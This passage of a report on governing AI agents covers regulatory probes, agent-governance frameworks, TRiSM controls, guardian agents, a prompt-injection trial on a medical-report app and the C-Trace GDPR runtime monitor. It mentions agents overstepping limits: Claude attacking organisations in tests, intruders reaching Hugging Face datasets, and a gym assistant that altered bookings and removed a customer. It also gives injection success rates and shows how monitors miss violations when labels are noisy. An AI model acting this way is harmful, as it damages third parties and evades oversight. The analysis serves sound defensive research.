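States have also demanded information from OpenAI. Alabama announced a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California served one on September 30 (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Fifteen states have jointly demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered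 his office's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep working with his office. Even extensive published reports evidently do not always satisfy regulators, who may also want the records behind them.

### The European Commission's next step

The European Commission may soon open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic too. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or slip to January. Anthropic is involved because its Claude model attacked three organisations during the company's own tests. The Commission itself says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. It has not found that either company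 broke the law.

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, while some legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. Both incidents happened during tests, so the outcome may depend on how broadly the research exemption applies.

Even a large fine would not compensate anyone whose data the agents accessed. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets. The revised Product Liability Directive would not cover this even if it happened next year, because the directive compensates people whose data a product destroys or corrupts, and these datasets were only accessed. The customers would have to rely on their contracts with Hugging Face, on data protection law if the datasets contained personal information, or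 on proving that OpenAI was negligent.

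## What do official frameworks and standards require?

Courts mostly deal with harm after agents have caused it, while governments and standards bodies publish rules and advice meant to prevent it. The EU can fine companies that break its AI Act, but companies are free to ignore most of the rest.

The AI Act is the only law among the main documents. Two others are standards, and a company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI, for example by assigning roles, assessing risks and auditing itself. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is specifically for agents and links certification to insurance.

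The remaining documents are voluntary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the Singapore government's advice to organisations that deploy agents, revised in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, describes ten major risks in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes an initiative on agent standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in February. The newest document is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo that grew out of a workshop with the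 Brookings Institution, a US think tank.

In the table, (I) marks a provision about interaction between agents or AI systems, and (S) marks one that applies to each agent or system separately.

| Document | Status | Interaction | Error correction | Accountability | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, partly postponed | Foreseeable misuse includes misuse arising from interaction with other AI systems (I) | People can override or stop a high-risk system (S) | Separate duties for providers, deployers and model makers (S) | Automatic logs (S); follow-up after launch covers interaction with other AI systems where relevant (I) |
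| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Nothing specific to agents | Correct problems and their causes (S) | Assign roles, including between suppliers and customers (S) | Event logs and internal audits (S) |
| AIUC-1, 2025 version | Certifiable standard | Concentrates on individual agents | Plans for responding to failures (S) | Assign responsibility for the agent (S) | Logs and repeated outside tests (S) |
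| IMDA | Voluntary advice | Structured messages, limited shared memory, joint tests (I) | Human approval before irreversible actions (S) | An identity for each agent; defined roles for teams and vendors (S) | Logs of exchanges between agents (I); checks on human reviewers (S) |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Voluntary advice | Controlled handoffs, authenticated messages, expiring delegations (I) | Rollback to a known-good version (S) | Policies that define who owns each risk (S) | One audit log for all exchanges between agents (I) |
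| OWASP | Voluntary list of risks | Insecure communication between agents (I) | Cascading failures (I) | Abuse of identity and privileges (S) | Suggested with the individual risks (S) |
| NIST | Voluntary, in preparation | Not settled | Not settled | Consultation on agent identity and authorisation (S) | Not settled |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Voluntary proposals | Tests for conflict, collusion and manipulation (I) | Automated containment (I) | Agent IDs, liability and insurance (I) | Continuous monitoring and incident reports (I) |

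### Advice for connected agents

An insurer that followed the Singaporean and Five Eyes advice would give each agent its own identity and permissions, restrict what passes between agents, log their exchanges, test the agents together and ask a person before irreversible actions. These measures resemble those of Reid and colleagues, who leave the safety of single agents to other publications such as the Five Eyes guidance.

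Following IMDA's advice might not have prevented the flood-claim error. IMDA recommends structured messages to reduce unintended instructions passing between agents, which is mainly a security concern. The insurer could have adopted them for that purpose, included only one field for the invoice total, and still paid $4,200.

The two documents differ on which tasks are suitable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA lets an organisation decide how much risk to accept. One of its case studies describes an agent that Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses to pay salaries. Each month, the human resources director issues a signed authorisation that sets a ceiling on the total payment. The agent receives reference numbers instead of salaries and bank details, and secure hardware blocks anything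 outside the authorisation. The Five Eyes rule is a sensible default for an organisation without such controls, but if applied strictly, it would rule out uses where software outside the agent can limit most of the damage.

IMDA and the Five Eyes guidance also differ on delegation. IMDA recommends that permissions be non-transferable by default, so a booking agent could not simply pass its authority to a payment agent. The Five Eyes guidance accepts delegation if it has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Both restrict inherited authority, but neither explicitly requires authority to narrow at every step.

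IMDA is less strict about ownership than Reid and colleagues. It allows an organisation to link an agent's identity to a supervising agent or a department instead of a named person. An insurer that links its payment agent to the orchestrator still has to record who is accountable for the orchestrator.

The Five Eyes guidance recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. It does not specify how different the approving agents should be, and three copies of one model may all approve the same bad payment. IMDA suggests tracking how often human reviewers overrule the agents and how quickly they respond. If reviewers rarely overrule the agents, they may be approving everything, or the agents may be making few mistakes. The insurer could find out which by planting known errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

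The frameworks cover error correction in the least detail. The Five Eyes guidance recommends rolling agents back to known-good behaviour, which can remove a faulty update but does not correct the records or payments the agents have already changed. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked its guidance to a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far in advance. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

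OWASP's list is useful for finding ways to attack a system. It covers forged or altered messages and errors that spread from one agent to the next. As a security list, it is less suited to harms that involve no attacker or malfunction, such as tacit collusion between sellers' agents. The Five Eyes agencies warn that existing threat lists may miss attacks specific to agents, but they are criticizing OWASP's older list for language-model applications. They mention the newer agentic list only as further reading.

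### What a certificate can show

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing AI. The insurer could hold one and still use free-text handoffs, as long as it had assessed and accepted the risk. AIUC-1 comes closer to checking performance because it includes technical tests of the agent. But it concentrates on individual agents, so certifying three agents does not certify the pipeline they form.

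NIST has not yet issued a standard for AI agents. In early 2026 it asked for comments on agent security and on its concept paper about identity and authorisation. NIST also planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A company that wants to prepare could start with agent identities and permissions, since NIST, IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies are all working on them.

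### The AI Act and a hiring system built from three agents

The AI Act's strictest rules, which cover "high-risk" systems, probably would not apply to the burst-pipe pipeline. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. It also includes hiring. Suppose an employer connects agents from three suppliers: one summarises applications, one interviews candidates by chat and one ranks them.

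Most of the duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system or puts its name on it. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer. If one firm sells the three agents as a package, that firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the employer connects the agents itself, it probably becomes the provider of the combined system, even though it built none of them. A deployer also takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies another company's system, rebrands it or repurposes it for a high-risk use, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). An employer could take on these duties by using a general office assistant to rank candidates.

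#### Risks and suppliers

The provider has to look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including misuse from interaction with other AI systems. Suppose the first agent shortens "fourteen months of parental leave" to "fourteen-month gap", and the ranking agent marks the candidate down for it. Testing each agent separately could miss this because the summary is accurate and the ranking agent never sees the reason for the gap. A provider that had run only such tests would find it hard to argue that it had looked for foreseeable risks.

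The provider also needs a written agreement requiring its suppliers to give it the necessary information and technical access, though many free and open-source components are exempt. This helps in a federated setting, but not when a candidate sends a personal agent to answer the interview questions, because that agent's developer supplies nothing to the employer.

#### Records and oversight

A high-risk system must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not explicitly require the log to contain every message between agents, but the employer would have good reason to keep those messages because they make failures much easier to trace. If candidates can complain after six months, the employer should also keep the logs for longer.

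People overseeing the system must understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, and be able to override or stop it. A recruiter who sees only the final ranking can reject it but cannot tell that the parental leave was left out of the summary. To oversee the combined system effectively, the recruiter would therefore need access to the original applications and enough time to read some of them.

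#### Duties of model makers

Companies that make general-purpose models must document them and give information to the developers who build on them. Makers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use can decide whether it falls in this group, and that the risk assessment must consider the model's use in agents.

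The combined system still needs its own tests, even when these duties are met. The agents could share blind spots because all three suppliers built them on the same model, and the model's maker may not know that they did. Only the employer or the firm that sells the package can find out.

### What is in force and what the EU has postponed

The EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules for systems such as the employer's were due to apply. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026.

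| Rules | Apply from | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025; additions from December 2, 2026 | In force |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | In force |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Postponed |

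*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the duties for high-risk systems on risk management, records, human oversight and supplier agreements. The duties remain, but the employer has 16 more months to prepare for them.

Some rules already apply to the hiring system. The interview agent must make clear from the start that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent technology, points out that an agent that talks only to other machines does not need to give this notice, so the ranking agent is exempt. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces, with limited exceptions, so an interview agent that tried to read candidates' emotions might already be illegal.

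The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and were still developing the rest. A company that follows one of these official "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the same presumption.

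In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems without reducing what she sees as excessive demands. The delay does have a practical justification, since a company cannot easily build to a standard that doesn't exist yet. But it helps only if the standards are ready well before December 2027, and it leaves job applicants without the Act's high-risk protections until then.

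### Does following the advice help?

The Singaporean framework offers the most detailed evidence of use because it includes case studies from named organisations. The software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and agents may not handle the remaining 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rate. It also classes access requests as "fully reversible", although someone given access by mistake could read information before staff withdraw that access.

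By default, the drug company MSD confines agents from outside vendors to the vendors' own products, since each vendor may not have tested what its agents do on other platforms. This avoids many failures between different vendors' agents by preventing them from interacting, but MSD also gives up whatever the agents could have done together.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025. It limited them to its own staff and lower-risk systems, and did not let them connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. It built central logging before allowing wider use. Constant approval requests were a burden, so GovTech let staff choose a sandbox in which agents could run some commands without asking. This suggests that a gradual rollout can reveal problems with the controls as well as with the agents.

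One case study departs from the framework's own advice. IMDA recommends giving agents only the access they need, but the data company Stability Solutions gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate across teams. Those agents also choose what information to give a separate agent that talks to outsiders. A mistake there could expose confidential data, although Stability's employees screen outsiders' questions.

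The organisations described their own work, and none of these accounts compares failures before and after adopting the framework. The accounts show that companies can put the recommendations into practice, but not how much harm this prevents. To help measure that, researchers could run the same pipeline with and without a recommended control, as in some of the experiments on structured handoffs.

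### Five areas for action

Most of these documents advise one organisation at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation also considers what governments, insurers and industry would have to do together. Its memo sets out five areas for action:

- Identify: develop standard IDs for agents and registries of models, so that investigators can trace actions to the parties responsible.
- Evaluate: build tests and sandboxes that show how agents behave with other systems, including whether they enter into conflict, collude or give in to manipulation.
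- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain emerging problems automatically, at the speed at which the agents act.
- Report: create ways to identify and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

A company can do some of the identification, evaluation and monitoring within its own systems, but reporting and incentives depend much more on others. If the insurer discovers that a repair firm's agent can trick its assessment agent, a warning would help other insurers, but the insurer itself gains little from publishing its own weakness. A confidential reporting system or a legal duty could change that. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but a trick that an insurer catches before harm occurs might not count as one.

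Incident reports would also make the proposed incentives more practical, because insurers need data on how often agents cause losses before they can charge careful companies less. Purchasing standards could work sooner, since a government department could refuse to buy agents whose supplier had not tested them alongside other companies' agents.

Agent registries are harder to design. Tech Policy Press compares them with the system that tracks ships' location, speed and ownership. The comparison supports a shared format for identifying agents, but ships last for decades, while a company may create thousands of agents that each run for two minutes. Registering the organisation and the type of agent would be more practical than registering every running copy. Automatic containment also needs a way to appeal, because it can block legitimate work, as a cap on payments can.

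The workshop behind the memo brought together 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's notice of a follow-up seminar. The five areas are the experts' judgement about what would help, and nobody has yet tested them as a programme.

### Is existing law enough?

Existing law already applies to agents, which is the case for relying on it. The law firm Mallesons writes that organisations in Australia will in many cases be liable for what their agents do under consumer protection, contract, privacy and negligence law. These laws apply whatever technology a company uses, so they do not need rewriting whenever agents change. The AI Act shows the risk of more specific rules, since the EU had to postpone parts of it before they applied.

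By contrast, Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and punishment, which the law has long used to control people who act on behalf of others, may not work for AI agents. These agents make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale, so Kolt concludes that new technical and legal infrastructure would be necessary. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), similarly notes that courts struggle with foreseeability and deterrence when an opaque agent acts against its designer's intent.

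The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a law can apply to an agent and still be hard to enforce. When one company runs all the agents, existing law may well be enough, because a claimant knows whom to sue and a court can demand the company's logs. In an open setting, the claimant may not know who deployed the other agent, and a stricter liability rule would not help identify the deployer. New duties to identify agents and keep records would solve that problem without replacing the general law.

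ITU describes one proposal that would reduce the liability of companies that log and disclose their agents' activity. This would give companies a reason to keep good records. However, a company could log everything, ignore the warnings in its logs and still pay less to the people it harmed. It would be safer to reduce penalties owed to the state and leave victims' compensation unchanged.

The EU has not decided whether agents need their own rules. The European Commission calls its thinking on them "only preliminary at this stage". In Australia, the National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* promises more guidance. For now, it advises companies whose agents connect to strangers' agents to assume they may face attack or manipulation, and to limit what those agents can reach inside the organisation.

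## What does trust, risk and security management prescribe?

The AI Act and the voluntary frameworks call for companies to keep logs, manage risks and oversee their agents, but mostly let them choose the software and procedures. Trust, risk and security management (TRiSM) is a family of frameworks intended to specify the controls that these rules leave open. Some vendors also promise that these controls can keep a company continuously compliant with fewer manual audits.

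### From Gartner to groups of agents

The research and consulting firm Gartner developed TRiSM for AI in general. Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* names two main risks: AI may expose sensitive data, and its inaccurate, illegal or otherwise unwanted output may do harm before anyone stops it. Gartner recommends five steps. A company first assigns accountability and sets policies, then lists all its AI applications, and then classifies its data and controls access to it. The fourth step is to install TRiSM technology, which comes after the policies are written because it enforces them. Finally, the company monitors and tests continuously.

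Palo Alto Networks' *A Guide to AI TRiSM* describes technology that scores the risk of each model, application and agent, maps the data they use, evaluates them continuously and inspects their behaviour while they run.

In *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) adapted the framework to multi-agent systems. They searched for work published between January 2022 and May 2025, shortlisted 250 papers from their titles and abstracts, then read those in full and selected 180. Four reviewers rated each paper on four questions, such as whether it documented its methods well. They excluded a paper or kept it only as background if it scored "low" on more than two questions. A purely theoretical paper or one with poorly documented methods could therefore qualify, so the 180 studies did not all test TRiSM.

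The review is a conceptual synthesis, and Raza and colleagues ran no experiments. They also acknowledge that many of the controls lack real-world validation.

### The five parts in a three-agent workflow

Suppose the insurer runs a smaller version of its pipeline with three agents, for intake, assessment and payment. The insurer would have different work to do under each of the five parts of the review's framework.

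Explainability means being able to show why the system reached a decision. Common techniques such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input influenced one model's output, but Raza and colleagues point out that these techniques miss dependencies between agents. A provenance graph, which maps the information each agent passed to the others, is a better fit. For the flood claim, the graph would show that the assessment agent worked from the intake agent's note, not the invoice.

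Model operations, or ModelOps, covers how a company tests, releases, monitors and withdraws its models. The insurer would give every model, prompt and tool a version number, try a new assessment agent on a few claims before using it on all of them, and keep the old version ready. It should also retest the other two agents, because a new model may write notes that they interpret differently.

Application security limits what an attacker or a confused agent can do. Each agent would get its own credentials for each tool, and only the payment agent could connect to the bank. Software would check the values in every tool call, and any untrusted code would run in a sandbox.

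To protect privacy, the insurer would give each agent only the data it needs and delete the agent's working memory after a set time. The review also recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can identify individuals from them. That could suit statistics about thousands of claims, but the insurer can hardly add noise to the amount it owes one customer.

For governance, the insurer would name an owner for each agent, assess the system's likely effects before launch, and decide which actions need human approval.

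The most practical part of the review is a table that matches 30 controls with the evidence a company should keep for each and the laws or standards each relates to. Human approval, for instance, produces approval records and relates to the AI Act's rules on oversight. A company could use the table to find gaps in its paperwork. But an approval record shows only that somebody approved a payment, not whether they checked it carefully or were tired and approving everything.

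### Logs and coded rules

The proposed log records what each agent received and did, like the logs that help investigators trace failures. It also links every outside effect, such as a payment, to whoever proposed and approved it. The insurer would keep the log in storage that reveals tampering.

Policy-as-code means writing rules in a form that software can check and enforce. In the review's design, the orchestrator compares each planned action with these rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. The insurer might write "block any automatic payment above $5,000" and "ask a person before changing a customer's bank details". If the orchestrator is a language model, a separate program should run the checks, as with delegated permissions.

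Raza and colleagues also favour adaptive rules, including access that depends on how far the system currently trusts an agent. For example, a rule could lower the payment agent's limit from $5,000 to $1,000 after three disputed payments in a day. The log would then need to include the version of the rule in force, so that an auditor could tell whether a $3,000 payment had broken it. Letting software tighten limits is safer than letting it loosen them, since a good record on small claims is weak evidence of how an agent will handle large ones.

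### Guardian agents

A guardian agent is an AI agent that watches other agents. In the review, guardians filter sensitive data and learn what normal behaviour looks like, while "operator" agents block forbidden actions. Gartner uses "guardian" more broadly, for agents that can review content, monitor other agents, and redirect or block their actions.

Gartner (2025) predicted that guardian agents would make up 10–15% of the agentic AI market by 2030, which is a forecast of sales rather than effectiveness. In Gartner's May 2025 poll of 147 IT leaders, only 28% had deployed any AI agents.

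Gartner published its first market guide to guardian agents in February 2026. Such guides describe what a new market offers and do not rate the vendors, as The Hacker News (2026) explains, so a vendor's appearance in one is not evidence that its product works. According to a summary by the security company Cato Networks, Gartner expects guardians to trace what agents do, evaluate them continuously, and inspect their actions and enforce rules on them as they happen. The summary also says Gartner favours guardians that are independent of the platform running the agents. Independence seems right for a company with agents on three platforms, because no platform's own safeguards would cover all the handoffs.

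But buying the guardian from another company does not guarantee an independent check, because the guardian and the system it checks may run on the same model or on models that make the same errors. Like any checking agent, the guardian also needs the original evidence, such as the plumber's invoice.

Guardians create risks of their own. A guardian that filters private data has to read that data first, so one that monitors the whole pipeline collects every customer's details in one place. Gartner's analysts warn that guardians could introduce "new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges", according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). They want companies to monitor guardians in real time and keep unalterable logs of the guardians' actions. A fixed spending cap needs less of this supervision because an ordinary program can enforce it.

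### A score for trust

The review also proposes ways to measure agents. One version gives this formula for an agent's trustworthiness:

T = (C + R + I) / S

C is credibility, or how accurate the agent's output is. R is the agent's reliability over time, I is how well it aligns with the user, and S is its self-orientation, or how much it pursues its own goals over the user's.

Another version of the review has a different formula, which Raza and colleagues designed to avoid "pathological behavior in scoring":

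T = (w₁C + w₂R + w₃I) / (1 + λS)

The three weights add up to 1, and λ sets the penalty for self-orientation. The table applies both formulas to invented scores for the assessment agent, with equal weights and λ = 1.

| Assessment agent | C | R | I | S | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first measured | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Half the self-orientation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 0.67 |
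| Half the self-orientation, less accurate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 0.58 |
| No self-orientation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | Undefined | 0.80 |

With the first formula, halving S doubles the trust score even though the agent is no more accurate. An agent whose accuracy has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 can still score far higher than before. An agent with no goals of its own gets no score, because the formula divides by zero.

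The review gives no procedure for measuring S. If the insurer used two language models to score the same agent's self-orientation, and got 0.4 from one and 0.2 from the other, T would be twice as high with the second score. This would be dangerous if the insurer also used T to decide how much the agent may spend.

The second formula is much more stable. Halving S raises the score by only 17%, and a value of zero causes no problem. But the less accurate agent still scores slightly higher than the original, 0.58 against 0.57. With λ = 0.5, the order reverses, and the scores are 0.64 and 0.67. The insurer therefore has to choose λ itself, and its choice can determine which agent looks more trustworthy. Both formulas also score one agent at a time, so they could score every agent in a pipeline highly even if information is lost between agents.

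Raza and colleagues suggest comparing whole systems by a weighted total of their scores for trustworthiness, explainability, performance for users, and coordination. They warn that a strong score can hide a weak one in the total, and recommend comparing the four scores separately and choosing the system with the highest scores. This identifies a best system only if one is at least as good as the others on every score. If one pipeline gets 0.9 for trustworthiness and 0.5 for explainability, and another gets 0.7 and 0.8, the insurer still has to decide whether trustworthiness or explainability matters more.

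### Scores for teamwork and tool use

The Component Synergy Score (CSS) is meant to measure how well agents work together. In one version of the review, it "counts or weights effective interactions between agents". In the other, it credits actions that enable or improve other agents' outcomes. Neither version gives a formula, and reasonable readings can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose 8 of 10 handoffs in one pipeline help the next agent, and 40 of 100 do in another. The second pipeline scores higher if CSS is a count (40 to 8), but the first scores higher if it is a percentage (80% to 40%).

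It is also unclear what counts as helping. The intake agent's note let the assessment agent finish the flood claim, so the note might count as an effective interaction even though it led to an overpayment. Rerunning the claim with and without the note could settle the question, but doing this for every handoff would require many extra runs. The review's table of controls still lists CSS scores among the evidence a company should keep.

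Tool Utilization Efficacy (TUE) is closer to usable. One version of the review defines it by five components, each scored from 0 to 1: choosing the right tool, giving it valid inputs, running it without errors, getting the right result, and working efficiently. A company can combine them in a weighted average or a geometric mean, which is zero if any component is zero.

Suppose the payment agent scores 0.5 on results, because only half its payments are for the right amount, and 1 on the other four components. With equal weights, the average is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.87. Both scores look good despite the errors. Raza and colleagues recommend always reporting the five components as well, which would show the low score for results. The insurer could also give results more weight, but it would still need a reliable way to judge whether each payment was right.

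Neither version of the review validates the two scores. The abstract of the journal edition, *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2026), presents them as a way to make coordination and tool use "measurable in practice". *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), a later survey of research on agents, lists them among the review's contributions but does not test them. Researchers could validate the scores by checking whether different assessors get the same number from the same log, and whether systems with higher scores fail less often.

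### What vendors promise

Companies that sell TRiSM products and services describe the benefits confidently. In *Implementing AI TRiSM in Agentic AI Systems*, Innodata promises that policy engines will "cut policy breach rates" and that building checks into software releases will "achieve continuous compliance and reduce manual audits". To support the first promise, a vendor would need to report the breach rate before and after, how it detected breaches, and how much permitted work the engine blocked. The second promise assumes that software can check everything an auditor would.

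Noxys' *AI TRiSM Explained* repeats a forecast that organisations which put AI transparency, trust and security into practice would see adoption of their models improve by 50% by 2026. The forecast is not a measured result, and people may adopt a system more widely even if it is no safer.

### A trial in a medical application

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) comes closest to a trial of TRiSM as a whole. Kearns used TRiSM to redesign an application that writes medical reports. In the original design, one agent had every tool, and the application assembled its prompts on the user's side of the connection, where the user could alter them. The redesign divided the work among four agents, limited each to a list of tools, assembled the prompts on the server, and screened requests for signs of an attack. Kearns tested both designs with five small models on invented patients, in 800 reports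 and 500 attacks.

| | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Successful attacks through retrieved X-ray records | 31% | 10% |
| Successful attacks through text fields | 42% | 25% |
| Successful attacks with aims outside the report task | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Successful attempts to change the diagnosis through text fields | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The last two rows group the same attacks by goal. The redesign almost eliminated attacks aimed at extracting data, misusing tools or replacing the report, because these needed access that it withheld. But the reporting agent's job includes writing a diagnosis, so narrow permissions could not stop it from writing a false one. Two fake physicians' notes that dictated the probability of Covid-19 deceived every model under both designs. The flood claim is a similar case, because every agent stayed within its permissions and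 only the information was wrong.

Kearns suggests having ordinary software insert the X-ray classifier's result after the model has written the report, so that injected text cannot change the result. Kearns did not test this. The insurer could similarly have a program copy the amount for the burst pipe from the itemised invoice.

The improvement made ordinary reports only 5–20% more expensive and a median of 7 to 22 seconds slower, depending on the model. It is less clear how much of the improvement was due to TRiSM. Of the 43 attacks that worked on the original design but not on the redesign, the tool list blocked 6 and the screening at most 6, and Kearns could not attribute the failure of the other 31 to any one control. The original design was also easy to improve on. Assembling prompts on the server is ordinary web security, which a competent developer could implement without knowing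 about TRiSM. Kearns proposes a well-secured single agent as the next comparison, which would be a much fairer test.

Kearns also scored the attacks alone, knowing which design each result came from. Kearns works for a partner of the company whose software the application uses, but the employer did not fund or take part in the study.

TRiSM means different things in the two studies. Kearns bases it on governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability and data protection. Kearns also classes limiting the data in prompts as a fairness measure, whereas Raza and colleagues class limiting data as a privacy measure. Two companies could therefore both say they follow TRiSM but have different controls, so a good result for one would not necessarily apply to the other.

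Kearns did not measure the effect on compliance. The study also tested software, whereas a full TRiSM programme includes named owners, impact assessments, audits and incident plans. To test those, researchers would have to follow several organisations for months, with and without the programme, and count the failures each one caught, missed and repaired.

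## Can software check rules while agents are running?

Other researchers have tested runtime monitors, the kind of rule-checking software that Raza and colleagues proposed. These monitors apply clear rules quickly and consistently. Most of the errors come from other steps, such as labelling what an agent is doing or translating a written policy into code.

### How a monitor reaches a decision

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor released in June that checks four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An agent must have consent for some uses of personal data, use data only for declared purposes, use no more than a purpose requires, and stop disclosing a person's data once that person has asked for its erasure.

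C-Trace sits between the agent and its tools. It records each message and tool call as an event and labels it with the kinds of personal data it contains, such as an email address, and the purposes it serves, such as support or marketing. A program finds the personal data in the text, while the purpose comes mainly from a table in which the company has assigned a purpose to each tool. C-Trace then tests the event against the rules, taking earlier events into account. If the event breaks no rule, C-Trace lets it through. If the only problem is unnecessary data, C-Trace can remove that data and test the event again. Otherwise it blocks the event. It logs every decision for auditors.

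The consent rule requires that if an event uses personal data for a purpose that needs consent, an earlier event must record consent for that same purpose. The following example applies the rule to a simplified conversation with a shop's customer-service agent.

| Event | What C-Trace records | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer asks for a refund and gives an email address and order number | Email address, order number | Allow |
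| 2. The agent looks up the order | Email address, order number; support | Allow, as support does not require consent here |
| 3. The agent issues the refund | Order number; support | Allow |
| 4. The customer claims to have agreed to marketing yesterday | A message, but no consent | Allow |
| 5. The agent tries to send a marketing email | Email address; marketing | Block, as no earlier event records consent to marketing |

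The customer's claim does not count because only the shop's own consent system, such as an opt-in box, can record consent. If the customer ticks the box and the agent tries again, the same email goes through. A filter that checked only the email could not distinguish the two cases.

C-Trace is an example of policy-as-code. Kahani and colleagues wrote its rules in three languages. One version runs alongside the agent, an auditor can run another on a stored log, and an independent program can check the third. The live version agreed with the auditor's version on all 720 test logs and with the third on all 400. This shows that the three versions are consistent, but not that the rules match the law. Kahani and colleagues call the rules one reasonable reading of the GDPR. C-Trace also cannot check duties outside a conversation, such as reporting a data breach.

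### What happens when the labels are wrong

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, each working alone: a shop assistant, an airline assistant, a clinical assistant and one that opens bank accounts. Each agent faced 400 dialogues written to provoke violations and 100 permitted ones. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini and did not refuse requests, so the test measured the monitor rather than the model's tendency to refuse.

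Simpler filters did badly. Microsoft's Presidio, which detects personal data in individual messages, stopped almost none of the consent violations because it does not track what happened earlier. A keyword filter blocked at least 98% of the bank's permitted dialogues, since opening an account requires sensitive data such as a government ID number.

With perfect labels, C-Trace let no violations through and flagged no permitted dialogues. This was nearly guaranteed, because its rules fire whenever a violation appears in the labelled record. Kahani and colleagues then removed data labels at random to see how many violations C-Trace would miss, and added wrong labels to see how many permitted dialogues it would flag. The ranges below cover the four agents.

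| | No noise | 10% noise | 25% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent violations missed | 0% | 5–10% | 12–28% | 37–53% |
| Undeclared purposes missed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unnecessary data missed | 0% | 2–3% | 8–24% | 20–45% |
| Disclosures after erasure missed | 0% | 0–12% | 12–33% | 16–60% |
| Permitted dialogues flagged | 0% | 0–16% | 0–24% | 0–54% |

The noise affected the data labels but not the purpose labels, so the zeros for undeclared purposes are not evidence of robustness. A table that the company writes itself should be more reliable than labels inferred from free text, but this experiment does not test that.

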